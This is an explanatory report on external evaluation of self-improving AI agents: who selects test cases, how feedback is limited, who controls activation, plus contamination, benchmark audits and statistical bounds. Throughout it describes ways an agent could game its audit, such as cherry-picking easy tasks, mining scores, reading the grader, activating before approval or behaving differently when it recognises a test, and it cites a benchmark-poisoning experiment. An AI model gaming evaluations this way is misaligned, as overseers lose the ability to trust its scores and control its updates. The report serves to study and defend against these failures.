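# What makes an evaluation external to an AI system: case selection, query limits and control of updates

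## The update loop and what "external" means

A self-improving AI system helps produce its own next version. Most such systems today combine a large language model with a scaffold, which is the written instructions, stored notes, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent that can carry out tasks with many steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by which part changes. Some systems retrain the model, while others rewrite only the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

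Programs that modify themselves predate language models by decades, and judging their results was already difficult. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, generated and tested changes to its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and discarded unproductive rules.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator determines what "better" means. An *evaluation source* is whatever supplies that judgment, such as a test set, a measuring instrument, a panel of experts or a record of past outcomes. It is *external* when the party being evaluated does not control the source's cases, its answers or what happens as a result of those answers. Otherwise, a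 rising score could mean either that the system has improved or that the evaluation has become easier to pass.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a coding agent fixes software bugs. It follows a page of instructions that it may rewrite, and its developers test it on 400 programming tasks. The version now in use, the *incumbent*, solves 240 of them, or 60%.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent of this sort that keeps submitting patches it has never run. The agent notices this when it reviews its recent work, and drafts a new instruction to run the tests before submitting. The revised page is the *candidate*, a proposed version that may replace the incumbent.

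To arrive at a change, the agent needs feedback, such as error messages, user complaints or results on a separate set of practice tasks. The *development signal* is any feedback used to propose, rank or choose changes. Suppose the agent writes twenty wordings of the instruction and keeps the one with the best practice score. That score overstates how well the wording works, because picking the highest score favors wordings that got lucky on the practice tasks.

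The claimed improvement therefore needs an *audit*, an assessment that played no part in producing or choosing it. The 400 tasks can serve as a *held-out test* for this purpose, provided nobody has used them for training, tuning or choosing between drafts. The incumbent and the candidate both attempt the tasks, and a *grader*, here a program that runs each patch against a list of checks, gives each system a score.

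A *gate* then decides whether the candidate may replace the incumbent. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, use a simple one. If b is the incumbent's audit score and c the candidate's, the candidate passes when

c ≥ b − δ, with δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

Here δ is an allowance for small losses, equal to a fixed minimum or a fixed fraction ρ of the incumbent's score, whichever is larger. With a fraction of 5% and a minimum of one point, an incumbent at 60 gives an allowance of 3, so any candidate scoring 57 or above is accepted. The rule blocks clear regressions but does not require improvement. A *false promotion* is the acceptance of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on the *target distribution*, the range of work the agent will meet. The rule allows some false promotions by design. In principle it could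 also allow a slow decline, since a slightly weaker candidate, once accepted, becomes the incumbent against which the next round is measured.

*Activation* puts the candidate into use. It should follow approval, but it is a separate step, and the loop's logic does not prevent a system from activating a candidate before it is approved. Once active, the candidate becomes the new incumbent and another round can start.

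Working systems already have this layout. *CARE* (2026), a loop for improving customer-service agents, runs each candidate through a simulation test that stays frozen during the evaluation, and a person approves each promotion. In *AskALCF* (2026), an assistant for users of a supercomputing facility, developers check each change against expert judgments from separate sessions. They promote the change only if the cases it targets improve and a set of control cases stays stable.

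### Why write protection is not enough

*Write protection* is a technical block on editing the tests or the grader. Without it, an agent could raise its score by deleting the tasks it fails. An agent that writes its own tests can also mislead itself without intending to cheat. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a strict version for a research agent that edits its own scaffold. Every proposal and every scorer runs in a fresh, isolated environment with a read-only file system. The builders never connect the hidden test cases or the scoring code to the environment where the agent works, so the agent cannot alter the grading or read its hidden grade.

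If the only safeguard is that nobody can change the 400 tasks, their answers or the grader, the test can still fail as an audit in three ways.

*The agent chooses which tasks to run.* Suppose 200 of the tasks are easy and 200 are hard, and the agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which gives the 60% above. The candidate, no better than the incumbent, asks for a quick evaluation on 200 tasks and picks 160 easy ones and 40 hard ones. It solves 156, or 78%, and every entry in the log is authentic.

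Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, make the general point by distinguishing integrity, which concerns who could have altered a record, from coverage, which concerns what the record is about. They cite a register of 3,413 public internet addresses, 82 of which had to be dropped because the reading might have been partial. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first eight megabytes.

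*The agent sees its score after every attempt.* In this case, all 400 tasks run each time. If the agent's ability stays the same, chance typically moves its score about two points from 60% at the success rates above. If it tries fifty equally good rewordings of its instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 64% on average, purely through luck. Seeing the scores may also lead the agent to instructions that suit only these 400 tasks. The tasks have then become development signal, even though nobody has changed them.

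*The new version runs before the verdict.* The agent switches to the candidate at once, although the audit takes a day. The result is 52%, a clear rejection. By then the candidate has worked on users' code for a day and may have drafted the next set of instructions. The developers can restore the old page, but Pu and colleagues point out that going back to earlier code does not undo actions the system has already taken or automatically repair other stored state.

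Each failure has its own remedy. Somebody other than the agent must select the cases, somebody must limit the *queries*, and the power to activate an update must lie outside the agent. A query is any occasion on which information from the test cases reaches the system or its developers, even a single accept or reject. The conditions that Guo and colleagues set for their gate correspond to these three remedies. The surrounding software, not the agent, fixes the audit cases. The agent never sees the cases or the scores and receives only one bit, accept or reject. A candidate that clearly regresses does not enter the next round. They state explicitly that external measurement cannot keep a worse version out of use without this last condition.

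A fourth question, separate from control, is whether the grader shares the system's errors. If a second copy of the agent's own language model replaced the program that checks the patches, the developers would still select the tasks, the agent would still learn one bit, and activation would still wait for approval. But if the model is wrong about how some software library handles dates, the agent will write the mistake and the grader will pass it. Chen and colleagues call the general case a self-confirming loop. When the producer and the evaluator of an answer share the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), their biases correlate. *CARE* gives diagnosis to a different model on the grounds that a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors.

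### External to what?

What counts as "external" depends on the boundary, and at least three boundaries are in common use. The narrowest encloses only the *model*. A wider one encloses the *update loop*, which includes the model, the scaffold, the practice tasks and the scripts that rank drafts and install changes. The widest encloses the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system and decides what to release.

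Whether the 400 tasks count as an external test depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the model, the update loop or the company. If the company's engineers wrote the tasks and a script feeds the score back after every attempt, the test is external to the model, which cannot alter it, but internal to the update loop, because the scores steer the loop's proposals. If the engineers instead hide the tasks from the loop and only rarely return an accept or reject decision, the test is also external to the loop, or nearly external. It is still internal to the company, which picked the tasks, can look at the results, can revise the tasks before announcing a product, and can release a version that failed. The test would be external to the company only if someone else held those powers, and hiring an outside evaluator does not by itself transfer them.

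*CARE* shows how easily these boundaries can be confused. An outside frontier model does the diagnosis, and the company's engineers repair faults that do not come from the in-house model being improved. Both are external to that model, but neither provides an independent audit of the company. Calling the arrangement "externally evaluated" would be accurate for the model but not for the company.

Externality also comes in degrees. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that auditors should grade independence instead of declaring it, and they score an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The first axis is control of the auditor. A party that reviews itself scores 0, another team under the same management scores 1, and an outside firm paid by the audited party scores 2. A score of 3 requires an auditor who is chosen and paid by someone other than the audited party and who can enforce access. The second axis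 is shared components, where the score rises as the auditor and the audited system have less technology in common. The third is evidence, where the score rises from the agent's own account, through logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can, to records that would resist fabrication from the start. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores.

In the example, a separate firm, paid by the developer, reruns the 400 tasks (2). An ordinary program with no learned parts grades them (3). The firm works from logs that the developer keeps and could edit (1). The audit gets the lowest of the three scores, 1, so better records would raise its grade but a more distinguished firm would not. The scheme does not count queries. A firm with top marks on every axis could still send the developer its scores each week, and after a year of weekly tuning the tasks would be development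 signal like any other. The grade is therefore useful alongside the question of who controls the cases, the queries and the activation, but does not replace it.

### Secrecy, accuracy and difficulty

People often confuse secret tests with external ones, but a company's own hidden tasks are still internal. Some tests also work without secrecy. If a program will be timed to see whether it has become faster, knowing this in advance doesn't help a slow program pass. Secrecy matters where a system could memorise the answers or tune itself to the cases, which makes it a way of limiting queries. It is one tool among several, and each verdict that gets out weakens it a little.

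An evaluation can be external without being accurate. Outside evaluators can write a wrong answer key, and a developer's careful in-house test may be the best measure available. Externality removes one source of error, the influence of the party under evaluation. Other errors can remain, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that "a high grade on a badly designed audit buys only well-attested irrelevance".

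Replacing the 400 tasks with much harder ones might lower the agent's score from 60% to 25%, which looks rigorous, but the evaluation is no more external if the agent still chooses which tasks to run. Easy tasks can make a good audit when the question is whether an update has broken something that used to work.

### How recent surveys frame the question

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers on self-improvement by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. Validation has three settings: a person reviews every change; an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment; or the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the papers fall under the second setting. The survey mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which uses a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement,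 which may also change the criteria of improvement.

By the survey's own account, the sorting is approximate, because keyword rules did much of it and a single annotator made the corrections. The larger limitation here is that the middle setting covers very different cases. It includes both a person who signs off on a test that the agent has queried a thousand times and a person who reserves a test for a single use, so knowing who validates an improvement does not establish whether the test still measures anything.

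Pu and colleagues come closer in a section on who controls the test. They write that separation has to cover the test data, the grading rules and access to outcomes. They also go further than most by noting that once acceptance decisions guide later proposals, those decisions are part of the experience from which the system improves, and any final report then needs separately protected evidence. For the coding agent, this means that if the developers use the 400 tasks in each round to decide which updates to accept, they need other tasks to produce the figure they publish.

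Pu and colleagues treat activation as part of the control boundary, which fixes who may propose, approve, implement, interrupt or revoke a change. They distinguish this from the modification boundary, which fixes the components that may change. In their view, a candidate may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only authority that approves it. They infer this rule from tampering that researchers have observed, and say its effectiveness still needs testing. They also compare types of systems by whether their feedback is independent. For coding agents, they say this depends on who owns the tests.

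## Who selects the test cases

A test score is an average over cases, so whoever selects the cases decides which kinds of work count and how much. Suppose 70% of the tasks users give a coding agent are easy and 30% are hard, and a test set matches this with 700 easy tasks and 300 hard ones. A candidate replacement is slightly better than the current agent at the easy tasks and much worse at the hard ones.

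| | Easy tasks solved (of 700) | Hard tasks solved (of 300) | All tasks solved (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 630 (90%) | 150 (50%) | 780 (78.0%) |
| Candidate | 644 (92%) | 90 (30%) | 734 (73.4%) |
| Change | +2 points | −20 points | −4.6 points |

A system that reports only the easy tasks shows a gain of 2 points, even though its score across all the tasks fell by 4.6 points. Write protection would not reveal the problem, because every case and every grade is intact.

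A report can include some hard tasks and still hide the loss. If a share w of the reported tasks is easy, the reported change is 2w − 20(1 − w) = 22w − 20 points, which is positive whenever w is above about 91%. A test with 95% easy tasks would still look mixed but show a gain of 0.9 points.

In statistical terms, selecting cases means choosing a distribution. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write Q for the target distribution and s(A, W) for the score, between 0 and 1, of system A on a case W. The true performance of A is its expected score on cases drawn from Q:

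V(A) = E[s(A, W)], with W drawn from Q.

The true improvement of candidate B over incumbent A is V(B) − V(A), which is −4.6 points in the example. The 2-point gain is also real, but it applies to a different distribution, one without hard tasks. Guo and colleagues note that an agent trying only to raise its score on its own tests may find that using easier tests takes the least effort.

### Tests written by the evaluated party

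The most direct way to influence the mix of test cases is to write them. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool that checks the notes an AI system stores about a conversation. It looks for notes that present hearsay as fact because they have lost a sign of doubt, such as "someone said". Kwon wrote a set of difficult phrasings, then added forty terms to the tool's word list to catch those it missed. Detection rose from 25% to 92%. On a similar set that Kwon wrote afterwards, the tool detected only 14%. That set had just fourteen phrasings, so the 14% is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

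Kwon was a careful developer testing an ordinary program. An agent that writes its own tests has a worse version of the same problem, because any case it overlooks is missing from both its work and its tests.

The remedy is to take cases from someone with no stake in the result. Kwon used 105,596 sentences that other researchers had already annotated for other purposes. On the documents not used for tuning, the tool found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. For one collection, Kwon also kept its creators' published split between development and test documents, because they had no stake in the outcome.

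### Choosing which cases to run

The evaluated party may decide which tests to run, even when someone else wrote them. The first safeguard is to declare a *sampling frame*, a list or rule, set in advance, that defines which cases are eligible. The second is to have another party draw cases at random from that frame.

In the example above, the expected change is positive only if at least 182 of the 200 selected tasks are easy. A random draw contains about 140 easy tasks, and the chance of reaching 182 is negligible. A random sample of 200 can still overstate the candidate's performance by chance, because individual results vary. But that error shrinks as the sample grows, and an evaluator can calculate its likely size, neither of which is true of the error from picking cases by hand.

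METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is an example of a declared frame. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, wanted to know whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept patches written by AI models. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. METR recruited maintainers by cold email and could cover only 3 of the projects and 95 of the tasks. It reported these numbers and checked that models pass the automated tests about as often on the 95 tasks as on the full set. This suggests that the 95 tasks are about as difficult as the full set, but it doesn't show whether the maintainers who answered are as strict as those who did not.

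Readers can make this kind of judgment only if someone documents the frame, and few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked the public documentation of 635 benchmarks against a list of items that a report should contain. The median benchmark covered 10.7% of the items. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection, only one party had reported results, so there was no second result for comparison.

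When the cases are drawn matters as well as who draws them. If they are drawn before the developers have finished the candidate, the developers can learn which cases were chosen, and this can influence their work. It is safer to draw the cases after freezing the candidate's code, weights and settings, because the candidate then cannot have been adapted to that particular sample, deliberately or not. This requires a new sample for every audit.

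Sun and colleagues need fewer test cases because they draw one sample from a pool of 60,000 before the run starts and reuse it in every round. The sample is independent of the search at the outset, but each verdict then reveals a little about the sample, and they have to limit and account for that separately. They also set aside another 50,000 cases, which play no part in any decision, to measure what the updates achieved.

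### Dropping cases as invalid

Some test cases are broken, and keeping them makes a score less accurate. But if the evaluated party looks for broken cases only among its failures, removing them biases the score upward.

The best-documented example comes from OpenAI, a model developer that had created SWE-bench Verified itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never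 mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 difficult tasks, not to all 500. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 and fails all 82. Dropping the flawed tasks would raise its score from 80% to 95.7% (400 of 418) without any change in the model. Each exclusion would be justified, but an audit of failures cannot find tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. If any of those remain, the new score would still be too favorable.

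OpenAI did not publish a corrected score of this kind. It stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, with a filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. A review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. This time the audit did find lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Removing those tasks would take successes away from some models. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

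OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it was judging, which weakens both audits as external evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility of a strategic motive, since a benchmark that has leaked into training data can make rivals look better. That is speculation, and OpenAI published its reasons along with examples that anyone can check. Still, a company that can retire a test after seeing its own results has some control over which tests count, even if it uses that control well.

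The remedy is to set the rule for exclusions before seeing any results, apply it equally to successes and failures, and report how many cases it removed. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, does this in a simple form in *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks and states that these are the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. That criterion concerns the test environment, not how well a particular model did. Kwon follows a similar principle by counting a model's unusable replies as misses instead of leaving them out.

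### Published cases and training data

A language model learns from large amounts of public text, which may include the answers to a public test. *Contamination* is the presence of test cases or their answers in the training data. The evaluated party then influences selection indirectly, because training has made some cases easy for this particular model even though nobody picked them for being easy.

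OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tested for contamination by having one model prompt others. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the correct patch and the tests. It then had up to 15 exchanges to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details they should not have had access to. One judge model rated how much each had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced the description and the patch when given only a task's identification number.

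These results show that each model had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points of a typical score come from memory. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but does not give the size of the effect. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. The benchmark's two faults reinforce each other here, because a model that remembers the answer will pass a test that demands an unstated name, while a good programmer who has never seen the task will fail it.

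Developers can reduce the risk of test cases leaking into training data by keeping test files behind passwords, or by adding a marker string that lets them filter the files out. Both methods depend on the developers' cooperation. Cases written after the model's training has ended give stronger protection. For GDPval, one of OpenAI's evaluations, the company has experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This reduces the risk of a leak, but OpenAI still controls the cases.

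When a system learns from its test cases, whoever supplies them can influence its later behavior as well as its score. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software should normally not trust. The improving agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

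### Cases drawn from the system's own logs

Logs of real use contain the work that users actually bring, but a system that keeps its own logs also influences what is in them. A task that the agent refuses or abandons may leave no record, and users who have given up on it for hard problems stop sending it those problems. If the share of hard tasks in the logs falls from 30% to 5%, the incumbent in the example above would appear to improve from 78% to 88% with no change in ability.

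Kwon used the tool to compare AI memory systems, each of which supplies its own stored notes as the test cases. A system can get a low rate of flagged notes by writing very few, or by writing notes so unlike the conversation that the tool cannot match the two. Kwon therefore reports three numbers together: the share of checkable notes that the tool flagged, the share of notes it could not match to a source, and the share of conversations from which the system stored nothing.

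For a coding agent, the equivalent is to build the sampling frame from requests as they arrive. Software outside the agent's control records each request before the agent acts, and another party draws the test cases from that record. A task the agent never finishes then stays in the frame and counts as a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when fresh cases are drawn at random, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose the coding agent runs its patches before submitting them only when a task is formatted like a benchmark problem. Its test score rises without any benefit to its users. The cases may have the right mix of subjects and difficulty, but they contain a signal that real tasks lack, so they no longer come from the target distribution.

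In the OpenAI audit, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on the task with the edit_only parameter that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The model had evidently inferred that an automated test would grade its patch, which indicates that hiding the tests does not keep their existence secret. This is weak evidence of a wider problem, because a single remark cannot establish how often models make this inference or whether GPT-5.2 would have written a different patch for a user.

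Recognition differs from contamination, since a model can identify a benchmark's format without having seen any of its answers. New cases in the old format may therefore prevent contamination but still be recognizable as a test. A better defense against recognition is to make test cases look like ordinary work, for example by drawing them from recorded user requests and presenting them in the same way. Reuel and colleagues list awareness, contamination and gaming among the issues evaluators should address before running a test.

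### Independence and relevance

Sun and colleagues require the test cases to be independent draws from the target distribution Q. The set as a whole must also be independent of the starting system, the development data and the randomness of whatever proposes the changes. Their guarantee against false promotions depends on this condition and on a second one that limits feedback.

Each part of the condition rules out a problem described above. If the agent picks the easy tasks, the cases are not draws from Q. If the developers tune the agent on tasks that later appear in the test, the test is not independent of the development data. If the tasks were in the underlying model's training data, the test is not independent of the starting system, even if the improvement loop never used them. Requiring independence from the proposer's randomness rules out a subtler problem, such as using the same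 random seed to generate proposals and to draw cases.

The test cases have to be relevant as well as independent, which is why they must come from Q. A thousand randomly chosen questions about medieval history would be independent of the coding agent's development, but they would not show whether it fixes bugs.

In practice, relevance is often harder to secure. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs and tests from real projects, yet METR concluded that the maintainers of those projects would reject many of the patches that pass. It had them review patches from five AI models together with the original human solutions. Passing the automated tests is therefore only a partial measure of whether a project would accept the code, no matter who selected the tasks.

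The target also varies between users. The fault the tool looks for made up 55% of the faulty notes Kwon examined from conversations full of hearsay, but 7% of those from business email. A test drawn entirely from one setting would give a poor estimate for the other, so the choice of Q needs a public justification before anyone samples from it.

### A limit on internal evidence

Could a system avoid the need for outside cases by examining its own evidence more carefully? Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how well this can work. Consider any gate that sees only evidence available to the agent, such as the results of tests the agent wrote. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a candidate of the first kind, and β the probability that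 it accepts one of the second. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same observable event. It ranges from 0, when the evidence has the same distribution whether the candidate is good or bad, to 1, when the evidence separates the two perfectly.

To derive the bound, let E be the event that the gate rejects. Then α = P₊(E) and β = 1 − P₋(E), so α + β = 1 − [P₋(E) − P₊(E)]. The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference for any event.

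Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's own tests pass, and they pass for 95% of good candidates and 75% of bad ones. These pass rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the rates of wrongly rejecting good candidates and wrongly accepting bad ones must add up to at least 80%, and at least one of them must be 40% or more. A gate that accepts whenever the tests pass wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 75% of bad ones. A stricter gate can accept fewer bad candidates only by rejecting more good ones.

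Selecting easy cases shrinks the distance between the evidence from harmful and useful updates. Suppose a second candidate solves 92% of the easy tasks, like the one at the start of this section, but has also improved on the hard ones. If the agent reports only easy tasks, the two candidates produce the same evidence and the distance is 0, so no analysis of the reported scores can tell the harmful update from the useful one.

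The bound is conditional, and Guo and colleagues are careful about its scope. Internal evidence can still be informative. If a bad candidate nearly always crashes and a good one never does, the distance is close to 1 and an internal gate can work well. The bound also doesn't show that the external gate they propose is the only solution or the smallest one that would work. An outside signal helps only to the extent that it separates good candidates from bad ones in ways that matter in real use, and the same arithmetic applies to an external test with irrelevant cases. How large the distance is for any actual system is an empirical question, and the Atari experiment described later in this report bears on it.

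### What self-improvement studies report

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) conducted a census to find out how often researchers test on cases that played no part in choosing the system. They searched a preprint server for papers that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and froze the list in October 2026 at 173 records. Of these, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

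On a loose criterion, 81 of the 90 (90%) evaluate the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it. On a strict criterion, which requires tasks that nobody used for any selection, the number falls to 54 (60%). The 27 studies that meet only the loose criterion fall short for different reasons:

- 14 also used the test tasks to choose something, for example by reporting whichever saved version scored best on them.
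- 5 kept only part of their main result separate from development.
- 8 did not state how the test tasks related to the improvement loop.

Even the 60% is probably too high, because of how the census obtained its data. An assistant based on a language model read each paper and proposed the codes. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's work. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174 of them. Overall, the assistant's first pass matched the settled codes in 81% of entries.

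The errors also tended to overstate how many studies used test tasks free of any selection. Of the 30 sampled studies, 29 stayed in the census. The assistant first credited 66% of these with such tasks, but the final figure was 41%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 59%. Among the sampled studies that describe themselves as recursive self-improvement, it was 45%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng revised their rules and recoded the other studies, but no human checked most of those codes individually, and they conclude that the census overstates this kind of evaluation. The human-coded 45% is the more trustworthy estimate, though it rests on only 22 studies.

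The choice of cases can greatly affect the size of a reported gain. One study in the census, on a coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine, reports that accuracy on the 60 tasks used for its evolution rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, or 42.4 points. On two benchmarks not used in its evolution, the same system gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the first gain would expect far larger gains elsewhere than the system achieved. Of the 114 studies, 24 report development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. Most studies do not publish the paired scores that would reveal such a gap, so this share is not a failure rate.

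The census also found problems with relevance. In the human-coded sample, 55% of the studies that describe themselves as recursive self-improvement present a broader scope in their title, abstract or introduction than the setting they tested. The strict criterion also concerns only how researchers used the test tasks, not who selected them. A team could pick its own tasks and still meet it, so an independent party probably chose the cases in fewer than 45% of studies.

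## How often the system may query the cases

A random sample drawn by an outside party gives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance only the first time it is used. Once the system or its developers use the result to decide what to try next, later scores on the same cases tend to be too high. The size of this bias depends on how many results they receive and how much information each one contains.

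### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen, Zhu and Zheng isolate the effect with a loop that cannot make progress, because every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system. The loop scores the starting system and N proposals on one fixed test, where their scores differ only by chance, and accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current system.

Each acceptance in this loop is a new record. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the latest of i scores has a 1/i chance of being the highest so far. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

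1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

For 99 proposals this comes to 4.2 acceptances, about two of them among the first ten proposals. A plot of the incumbent's score would therefore rise quickly and then level off, much as it would if the system were really learning.

The final incumbent has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score exceeds the true value by 2.51 standard errors on average. For 400 tasks drawn at random and a pass rate of 60%, one standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 points. (The earlier figure of two points was for a fixed mix of easy and hard tasks.) The loop would show a gain of about 6 points from selection alone, while a fresh test with an unbiased grader would show no gain on average.

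This calculation assumes independent errors, which real loops do not have. Two versions of a coding agent pass and fail mostly the same tasks, so a lucky draw of tasks raises both scores. Two independent versions would disagree on 48% of the tasks. If versions disagree on only 10%, and all pairs are equally correlated, the spurious gain falls from 6 points to about 2.8. If the errors are identical, the loop accepts nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not a bound. Researchers can measure the effect in their own loop by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help, since any gain that still appears comes from selection.

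### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three sources, which call for different remedies.

Suppose the agent submits eight equally good candidates in one round and the gate considers only the highest-scoring one. If each score has an independent error, with a standard error of 2.4 points, the winner's score will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

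*Repeated testing.* A test with a 5% error rate passes, on average, one useless candidate in twenty. If 99 useless candidates are tested independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one passes. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here leaves about 0.05% for each.

*Adaptation to earlier results.* Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even with fresh cases in every round, and standard corrections handle both. But those corrections assume that nobody used the test cases to construct the candidates. A self-improvement loop violates this assumption because the proposer builds later candidates from earlier results on the same cases.

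Suppose the agent tries about 200 small changes to its instructions. Each helps on some tasks and hurts on as many others, so none has any real value. The agent finds 25 that by chance score one standard error above the incumbent, and merges them. If the effects add up, the merged candidate has 25 times the chance gain of a single change, but the standard error grows only fivefold because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The candidate now scores five standard errors above the incumbent without being any better. It would pass even a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, which requires only about 3.5 standard errors.

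*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that a single round of adaptation can cause this failure when a test returns exact averages. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but this guarantee no longer holds for exact averages if each question can depend on earlier answers.

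### Measuring feedback in bits

The number of queries is a poor measure of exposure, because one query may return a single word and another the whole answer key. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues instead count the information released. If everything learned from the test so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of feedback. If the test would wrongly pass any one fixed candidate with probability β, the chance of a wrong pass across all these histories is at most 2ᵏβ. Ten bits of feedback can therefore multiply the chance of a wrong pass by up to 1,024.

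For a test of 400 tasks, the most that each kind of feedback can reveal is as follows.

| Feedback after each attempt | Possible messages | Bits per attempt | Bits after 99 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on every task | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 400 | 39,600 |
| Exact score | 401 | 8.6 | 856 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | 435 |
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 | 99 |

Releasing the tasks with their full answers reveals more than any entry in the table, since the system can memorise them. Accept-or-reject decisions usually reveal less than one bit each, because most are rejections. For example, there are about 3.8 million ways to place four acceptances among 99 attempts, so the full sequence of decisions reveals about 22 bits rather than 99.

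These counts translate into a limit on how misleading the final score can be. Combining them with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the following: with 95% confidence, the final score on n cases exceeds the true performance by no more than

√[(k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n].

After 99 bits of feedback, the limit on the error is 6 points for a test of 10,000 tasks, but 30 points for a test of 400, which is too loose to be useful. If the feedback fits into 22 bits, the limit for the larger test falls to 3 points. Publishing the exact score each time would raise that limit to 21 points, because each of the 10,001 possible scores carries about 13 bits. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller.

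Queries made by people count too. A developer who reads the failed tasks and then rewrites the agent's tools passes on information from the test, even if the agent never sees a score. A company that tries several private versions on a leaderboard does the same, as does an analyst who reruns a forecasting method on the same past events.

Restricting feedback to one bit doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that defeats a broad class of gates using only accept-or-reject decisions. It attaches each useless change to a small real improvement, sized so that the gate accepts the pair only if the useless change happens to do well on the test cases. After collecting enough of these lucky changes, it merges them into a candidate with no true gain, as in the example above. The construction uses artificial scores and does not cover every kind of pass/fail gate.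 The gates it does cover must require stronger evidence as promotions accumulate.

### Reading the evaluator's source

A system that can read its grader's source code, including the test cases, can copy the grader and run it privately any number of times. None of these runs will appear in the official query log. Read access to the source therefore counts as unlimited queries, even if the files are write-protected.

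In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public code of four program-evolution systems, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an evaluator scores each version. None of the four keeps the evaluator's source unreadable. They describe the four systems as five baselines because they run one of them, CORAL, with either one agent or four.

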